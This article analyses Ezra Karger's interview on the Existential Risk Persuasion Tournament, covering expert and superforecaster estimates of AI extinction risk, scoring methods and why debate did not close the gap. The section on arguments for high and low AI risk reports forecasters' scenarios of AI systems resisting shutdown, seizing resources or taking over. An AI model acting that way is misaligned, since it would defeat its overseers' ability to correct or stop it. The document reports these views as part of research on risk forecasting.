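# Ezra Karger's 80,000 Hours interview on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

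## The interview and the tournament it describes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Specialists on artificial intelligence, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change estimated the chance that humanity would die out, or suffer some lesser catastrophe, by 2100. A group of superforecasters did the same. These were people whose forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions had proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The two groups then tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, organised the tournament and published the results in July 2023.

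Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed those results with Luisa Rodriguez in episode 200 of the podcast produced by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published the episode and its transcript on 4 September 2024 as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he studies how government policies affect children and households. He runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, and is also a superforecaster. Much of the conversation concerns a disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters about AI. By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

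### Origins

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had just made the risk of pandemics vivid, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice* (2020), which included a table of his own estimates of the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. Many people cited the table, but Karger worried that it recorded one person's judgement on fields in which he was not always a specialist. Karger could find no systematic survey of many experts on all the risks together, only think-tank reports with a single number and a conference poll that people had answered in a hurry. Rodriguez had found the same gap years earlier, when she tried to estimate the odds of nuclear war from what she could find on Google Scholar.

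Published estimates of "risk from AI" were hard to compare because, Karger told Rodriguez, they covered everything from AI that annoys people to AI that kills everyone. His team spent about six months writing definitions so that participants who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. He did not expect the figures to settle the matter, since experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", but he wanted people in policy debates to have a stated starting point. He compared this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have given their expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

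A few months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the main obstacle. Forecasting tournaments work because forecasts can soon be checked against events. But questions that resolve within a year or two may have little bearing on extinction, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. The paper proposed asking both short-term and long-term questions and scoring them by different methods.

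### Stages and participants

Participants first gave forecasts and written reasons alone, before seeing anyone else's. In the second stage, FRI put them into teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with the experts' fields mixed, and they discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. FRI then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument and revision. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and discussions, and members could revise their forecasts once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) describes the same sequence and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words.

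The full report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. In the interview, Karger rounds each group to about 100. Two pages on the Effective Altruism Forum, a post Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI and FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the figures for the two groups. Hadshar's table shows the error, because it lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 her post counts in total.

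The 80 experts covered several fields, so any one "expert" figure is based on far fewer people. Thirty AI experts answered the question on AI catastrophe, and 29 answered the one on extinction. Clancy counts 14 biosecurity experts, and Karger remembers about ten experts on nuclear war. In groups of ten or fourteen, the median can shift a lot if two or three people drop out. FRI also surveyed members of the public, separately from the tournament.

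### Questions and definitions

The tournament had 59 questions, by Clancy's count. Everyone had to answer the ones about existential risks, most of them for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024, and could answer more.

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out by a stated date, and FRI counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Catastrophic risk is the probability that, by a stated date, at least 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. Ten percent of today's population is about 800 million people, more than ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

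Both definitions count deaths, so they exclude a future in which people survive under the permanent control of an AI system. Ord would count that future as an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His estimates also cover a different period, ending in 2120. Part of any gap between his figures and the tournament's therefore comes from differences in what was estimated.

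FRI handled biological threats differently because its funders worried that discussing engineered pandemics could give dangerous people ideas. The main tournament had no question on pathogens that kill 10% of humanity or all of it. Participants forecast pathogens that kill more than 1%, and FRI asked about the worse outcomes in a single survey afterwards.

### Rewards for accuracy

For questions that resolve by 2024 or 2030, FRI held back part of its grant to pay bonuses under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, her penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not. Suppose she really believes the probability is *q*. Her expected penalty is then

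*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and the remaining term is zero only when she reports *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.25 if she reports 10%. The rule barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% adds only 0.000081 to her expected penalty, although her report is ten times her belief. Karger and colleagues listed choosing a scoring rule for such small probabilities among the ten challenges of a tournament like this one.

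A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone now, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another well-chosen group will forecast. On the long-run risk questions, participants first gave their own beliefs, which earned them no money. They then made separate predictions of how the superforecasters and the experts in the field would answer. FRI could score those predictions without waiting for the event.

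Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that asking people to guess each other's answers can bring out honest ones. In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. Each can write 0 without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write 0, nobody gains by changing their answer, so that outcome is stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can match her only by doing it too, and 500 million becomes the only stable answer.

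This reasoning depends on everyone expecting careful work to lead to the same answer, and people dispute this when the question is extinction from AI. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased earns more by copying the bias than by reporting the truth. Karger told Rodriguez that someone who had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50%. He and his colleagues see the problem and propose choosing a target group with a strong record, but no group has a record on extinction.

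They have a neater reply to the related worry that a forecaster will ignore a useful fact because the other team may not have found it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

They also ran an experiment in June 2021, for which they recruited 1,479 members of the public online (Karger says 1,500 in the interview) and kept 1,284 after removing people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, giving a middle estimate and a range for each. They were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In the second, the same prizes went to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, had a lottery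 for the same money. A separate set of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. Lower numbers in the table mean greater accuracy, and zero is the control group's mean.

| Condition | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

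Reciprocal scoring clearly beat no scoring. On the middle estimate, which the researchers had named in advance as the primary measure, it did as well as the Brier score (p = 0.40). On the full range, the Brier group did better (p = 0.03), so Karger's description of the two in the interview as "pretty equivalent" is slightly generous. The larger limitation is that participants forecast familiar quantities less than four weeks ahead, and success there is weak evidence for a method that must work over 78 years.

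In the tournament, superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, than experts did. Within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

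None of this money depended on the headline forecasts, such as 3% or 0.38%. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger told Rodriguez that FRI's report focuses mainly on the unincentivised answers, the kind that earlier expert surveys also collected. The paid predictions may have made people think harder about the unpaid answers next to them.

FRI also tried paying bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. FRI wanted arguments that moved people towards the truth, and a prize for persuasion alone would have rewarded good rhetoric even when it moved them away from it.

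### Who signed up

Tetlock's team posted a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay was $2,000 to $10,000. FRI also approached academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified applicants based on their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took more experts on AI than on climate change because it had more questions about AI.

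Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who wanted to spend four months on the tournament, and he does not claim that they represent experts in general. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to worry about extinction, particularly from AI, so these ties to the movement probably raised the expert estimates on AI, though nobody can say by how much. They explain the nuclear results less well. As a reader noted under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people in the movement usually rate nuclear extinction as unlikely, yet the tournament's nuclear experts gave it a much higher probability than the superforecasters did.

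Another reader there suspected a deeper kind of self-selection. Superforecasters see long forecasting tournaments as part of what they do, but joining one is a strange decision for a working scientist. The scientists who join may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could end this century. The experts' higher dropout rate seemed to this reader a sign of this. The reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields for the same task to see whether they also gave high estimates. This remains a conjecture, since nobody in the tournament took a personality test. The superforecasters had also selected themselves, by enjoying forecasting enough to excel at it and then volunteering for more.

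Karger concedes most of the criticism of recruitment. He told Rodriguez that it was "somewhat ad hoc" and that the experts were perhaps younger than the word "expert" suggests. Next time he would like to sample from a defined list of people, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts does with authors of computer science papers, so that readers know which population the answers describe. He also thinks that FRI asked too many questions, since most people did not answer them all and a narrower set would have produced better discussion. He argues that no earlier study got this much work out of experts and superforecasters on these topics, and that anyone can say of any survey that its participants should have thought for longer. This is a fair answer to the charge of low effort, but it does not address whom the experts represent.

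The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of FRI's report in the summer of 2024. The evaluators' suggestions included more statistical metrics and inference. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a later journal version of the report, and The Unjournal used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare it with the original. In that comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but several major suggestions, including the extra statistics, were missing. The Unjournal acknowledged that the model or the evaluators might be mistaken and invited FRI to respond.

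In its Effective Altruism Forum summary of the interview, *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 80,000 Hours called the tournament "recent". One listener replied that the data were outdated and misleading, and offered to retract a downvote once the author made clear when the tournament had taken place. The episode page on the charity's site gives the year, 2022. The complaint has some merit on AI, because the forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 22 months before the interview came out.

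## The forecasts of human extinction from AI

### Final forecasts for 2100

When the tournament closed in October 2022, both groups rated AI as the most likely single cause of human extinction by 2100. The table gives each group's median forecast. "Experts" means specialists in the field in the rows for AI and nuclear weapons, and all the experts in the row for any cause. The last column shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

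| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 |

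The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Karger's figures in Rodriguez and Harris match them after rounding, except that later in the conversation, and in the highlights at the top of the episode page, he mistakenly gives 6% and 1% for extinction from AI, which are the figures for extinction from any cause.

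The two groups were much further apart, in relative terms, on nearer dates. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For 2050, the AI experts' forecast was 1.1%, about 37 times the superforecasters' 0.03%. Superforecasters therefore placed more than 90% of this century's risk after 2050, while AI experts placed a little under two-thirds of it there.

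A median also doesn't measure how far people within a group disagree. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an FRI analyst wrote that one superforecaster had initially put extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while others entered exactly zero. The mean of such forecasts depends mostly on the few highest answers. Among 88 people, the 21.9% answer alone raises the mean by about 0.25 percentage points, or about 2,500 times the group's median.

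### Agreement on natural risks

Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might give higher figures for every risk, perhaps because they were less accurate with small probabilities. The forecasts for natural causes such as asteroids and solar flares are evidence against this. Both groups put the chance of extinction from these causes at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If the experts habitually inflated small risks eightfold, they should have inflated this one too.

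But natural risks have a long historical record, so optimists and pessimists who look up how often large asteroids have hit the Earth will arrive at similar figures. Experts could still overestimate risks without such a record, and AI is the clearest case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so a general view of how fragile the world is probably influenced many answers. The agreement on asteroids rules out a uniform numerical bias, but not shared pessimism among experts, or shared complacency among superforecasters, about things that have never happened.

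### Arguments for high and low AI risk

FRI's research assistants condensed about a million words of discussion of AI into a list of recurring arguments. The list leaves out anything that persuaded people but that they didn't write down. Most arguments concern how fast AI will progress, whether developers can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend) and whether people will give it power.

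Worried forecasters pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. They expected scaling laws to hold, meaning that models would keep improving regularly as developers added data and computing power. Some also thought an AI able to improve itself might advance very suddenly. Sceptics expected regulation, limits on data or the need for new scientific breakthroughs to slow scaling. They also cited the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI.

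The worried forecasters argued that safety research was falling behind and that developers would underinvest in it, partly because the risk sounds strange. If AI advanced suddenly, developers might get only a few attempts at alignment. Sceptics replied that the safety field was growing and that AI systems could help with the work. Some added that an AI would have no ill intent, but the worried forecasters' case did not depend on malice. They described systems that resist being shut down, or use up resources people need, in order to achieve some other goal.

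The dispute about deployment was mainly about how people would behave. Sceptics thought that nobody would hand critical systems to an AI they considered dangerous, and that governments would regulate in time. Their opponents expected companies and armies to let AI make decisions because those that did would outpace the rest.

Sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried forecasters replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies nobody has yet invented. This disagreement explains little of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts. Remoteness does much less to prevent a catastrophe that kills 800 million people than to prevent extinction, and the experts' figure for such a catastrophe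 was already 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The experts' figure for extinction is 25% of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is 18%, so the step from catastrophe to extinction widens the gap by a factor of only 1.4.

On nuclear risk, by contrast, the groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven for extinction. While they disagreed about whether an AI disaster would happen at all, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

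### Capabilities and economic effects

Karger was struck that the groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. The median expert expected "advanced AI" by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively.

AI experts and superforecasters were much further apart on economic growth. The experts saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance. Karger thinks this is a key reason they disagree about risk. Someone who expects society to absorb new capabilities slowly, under regulation, will not expect explosive growth or a sudden loss of control.

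The agreement on capabilities depends partly on a modest definition of "advanced AI". A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, although the same group thought "advanced AI" was as likely as not by 2060.

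Another comparison in FRI's summary supports the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers can afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a year of economic growth above 15%. FRI replaced some of Cotra's inputs, such as the future price of computing, with the superforecasters' forecasts, and the model gave roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When FRI asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%, so most of them must have rejected something else in the model. Their answers were also not fully consistent, since 3.75% by 2070 is higher than the 2% to 3% that Karger reports for 2100.

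The same survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 6% for the AI experts and 1% for the superforecasters, compared with 2% and 0.225% without the assumption. When they instead assumed a year of explosive growth by 2070, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 5% and 3%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. However, the conditional questions were not limited to extinction caused by AI, and 1% is no higher than the superforecasters' tournament figure for extinction from any cause. The wording may therefore explain part of the increase. Only 23 experts answered these questions, but their replies suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether and when such changes would happen than about how dangerous they would be.

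All these dates were forecast in 2022. When the first questions resolved, FRI found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

### Ord and the surveys of AI researchers

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all sources. Both figures are well above the tournament's, but they cover about 100 years rather than 78 and use his wider definition.

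If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over 100 years corresponds to 1 − 0.9^0.78, or 7.9%, over 78 years. If the annual risk instead rises steadily from zero, the 78-year risk is 6.2%. The longer period thus accounts for about a fifth to two-fifths of Ord's 10% estimate.

The difference in definitions would have to explain the rest of the gap. For Ord's 7.9% to be consistent with the AI experts' 3%, about 60% of the AI catastrophes he has in mind would have to leave more than 5,000 people alive. This is plausible, since an AI could control the world without killing everyone. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, the share would have to be 95%, which is harder to believe, especially as they gave only a 2.13% chance to AI killing even a tenth of humanity. Ord and the AI experts may therefore hold much the same view, while the superforecasters really do disagree with him. The totals for all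 causes give a similar result. Ord's 1 in 6 becomes 13.3% over 78 years, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

Ord and the superforecasters agree only in part on the relative size of the risks, though Hadshar writes that they agree. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' extinction figures make it five times as dangerous. They differ even more on engineered pathogens, to which Ord gives 3.3% and the superforecasters 0.01%.

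AI Impacts surveys a much larger population, researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences. In 2022, its median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In its 2023 survey, the median for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was also 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high answers. The 5% median is about 1.7 times the 3% median of the tournament's AI experts, and the survey's definition is broader. The mean is almost five times that 3%, but comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference between the groups. Karger told Rodriguez that the experts' forecasts were roughly in line with earlier expert surveys, and these medians support that.

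Nobody had systematically asked superforecasters before, so there are no earlier figures to compare with theirs. Not all skilled forecasters share their view. A reader of FRI's summary pointed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover is not the same as extinction, but that distinction alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

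### Ratios and percentage points

FRI describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, since the extinction forecasts differ by 2.6 points for AI and by less than half a point for nuclear weapons. But as ratios, the disagreements are almost the same size, 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons. Karger declines to say which measure is right, because that depends on how someone wants to use the forecast.

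In a population of 8 billion, the experts' 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 30 million. A $1 trillion programme that removed one-hundredth of the risk would save 2.4 million expected lives at about $420,000 each on the experts' figure, or 304,000 at about $3.3 million each on the superforecasters'. A government willing to pay $1 million per life would fund the programme in the first case and reject it in the second, because the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. If the two groups had said 60% and 50%, the gap in percentage points would have been wider, but the cost per life would have differed by only a fifth and the government would have funded the programme either way.

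Percentage points matter when a policy sets a limit on total risk. A government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5% has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' 12% is right, but has already met its target if the superforecasters' 2.13% is right. Percentage points also measure the harm in dispute. The difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of extinction is 800 million expected deaths, almost four times the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

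Neither measure determines which risk should get additional money. When FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was that superforecasters, in the survey at the end of the tournament, gave the largest share to nuclear risk when asked to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. This fits their view that a nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as likely as one from AI.

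### What the public said

FRI also asked the extinction questions to several hundred college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median forecasts were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. Karger's first thought was that FRI might as well have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

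FRI then asked the same people again, after showing them eight or ten events with known low probabilities. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest figure that remained. Karger thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a precise estimate.

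He recalled an interview in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, then suggested about 15%.

In the experiment, FRI changed the scale as well as adding examples, so people answered first in percentages and then in odds. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people associate percentages with ordinary events, such as elections, and odds with lotteries, so "0.1%" sounds small and "1 in 1,000" sounds large. Another thought the very unlikely examples mattered more, and proposed a test that would vary the scale and the examples separately.

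It is unclear whether the tournament's own forecasts would have moved in the same way. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem accepted this but replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the public's answers can fall by six orders of magnitude, the experts' could fall by three or four, which would still be a weaker effect.

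The nuclear forecasts are some evidence for the employee's side. For extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, the public gave 1%, 1% and 2%, as if 1% were the lowest possible answer. The nuclear experts gave 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%, and the superforecasters went lower still. Both groups evidently gave forecasts below 1% without being prompted to, so their AI figures are probably not just the smallest numbers that came to mind, though they could still be inaccurate. They may also have been anchored by FRI's background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

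Comparison figures can also improve a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check answers like this one, so they can learn which ways of asking work best for rare events before using them for questions about extinction. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind for FRI. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold.

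## Why debate did not close the gap

### Changes of mind during the tournament

Between the first private forecasts and the close of the tournament in October 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The narrowing came entirely from the experts, since the superforecasters had moved away from them by lowering their own estimate.

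A gap in percentage points can halve in this way even if neither group persuades the other. If both groups had heard the same reassuring news and halved their odds, the experts would have gone from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%, leaving a gap of 2.8 points, close to the real one. Karger thinks news may have played a part, and that the experts may have become less worried because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time.

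He also distrusts the statistical test. The narrowing has a p-value below 0.05 only if each forecast is treated as independent. Participants argued in teams and read the same news, so one argument or headline could move several of them at once. For example, if each team had five experts whose changes of mind had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average change would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times that of independent forecasters, and a p-value of 0.05 would become about 0.19. The tournament also had dozens of questions, most of which showed little convergence, and a few can pass a 5% threshold by chance.

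Dropout makes the change harder still to interpret, because more experts than superforecasters left before the end. A median can fall when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Five experts who answer 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20% have a median of 6%, and if the two most worried leave, it becomes 3%. Dropout could also make debate look less persuasive than it was, if the people who left were the most open to persuasion. Karger considers dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind but not for the final figures, because he thinks the people who left would not have moved much, though he gives no evidence for that. His other reason, that those who stayed barely moved, fits the AI experts poorly, since their median halved.

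The debate varied in quality. FRI paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments most useful, and Karger, who read the exchanges as an administrator, thought some were excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing". An expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further. Everything happened in writing, and nobody helped pairs find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI's report on its follow-up study, quotes a participant who had half forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was mostly hype, and who was unprepared to argue with them.

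### The search for confirming evidence

In the 2025 version of the tournament report in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as Bayesians, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where events would not soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

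The extreme long-range forecasts can also be explained without bias. Someone who expects exponential progress and someone who expects slow progress can agree about the next two years and disagree completely about 2100. As Karger said in the interview, an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line at the start. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, because participants were trying to win money by predicting one another's answers. But a person can misjudge other forecasters without misjudging AI. Both findings also concern only the worried participants, although the sceptics' low forecasts for 2100 carried just as little risk of embarrassment.

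Even perfect Bayesians might not have converged. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If two people agree on that factor, the ratio between their odds stays the same. They can share every argument, reason without error and still end up with odds a factor of eight apart because they started that far apart. Some participants probably did look for confirmation of their views, but the lack of convergence is only weak evidence that they did.

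### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers of the tournament report thought that the two sides had not argued for long enough, or that the wrong experts had made the case for concern. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg led an FRI study to test these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their written reasoning and for working well with others. For the concerned group, FRI wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and FRI found others among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Epoch. This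 dealt with the complaint about the experts. But people picked because they hold opposite views and defend them well may be harder to persuade than most.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics were also given a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent reading or sessions on sceptical arguments for the concerned group, so the project made a more thorough attempt to change the sceptics' minds.

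Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined this much more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than 1 million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. Like the tournament's definitions, this one left out most futures in which people survive under the control of AI. One reader of FRI's summary found this focus confusing, because they were about as worried as the concerned group but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

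At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. The gap at the end of the tournament was about eightfold, so FRI had assembled a disagreement about 30 times as large as the one it wanted to explain. Karger gives mistaken figures at this point in the interview, which imply that the tournament gap was sixfold.

Eight weeks later, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Five sceptics had raised their forecasts and four had lowered them, while a sixth had raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned group had lowered theirs, and none had raised them. Three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4's release that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason.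 The sixth had decided that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, which lowers the forecast under FRI's definition without making the future much better. The sceptics' arguments therefore account for little of the five-point fall in the concerned group's median.

### Engagement and understanding

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

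Poor engagement is unlikely to explain the gap after 50 to 100 hours of debate. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's case largely matched what that side had written. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

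Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because they judged for themselves how well the summaries matched and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said, without being asked, that it had not. A person can also state an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

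### Cruxes that resolve by 2030

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, events would eventually settle the disagreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these and an hour on each of a few. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

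To rank the questions, FRI calculated the value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change their estimate. Write *U* for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and *C* for a yes to the crux. Then

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*)),

where D measures the distance from the old estimate *p* to the new one *q*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

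The logarithms are to base 10. A crux scores highly only if the forecaster thinks both answers are reasonably possible and would react to them very differently.

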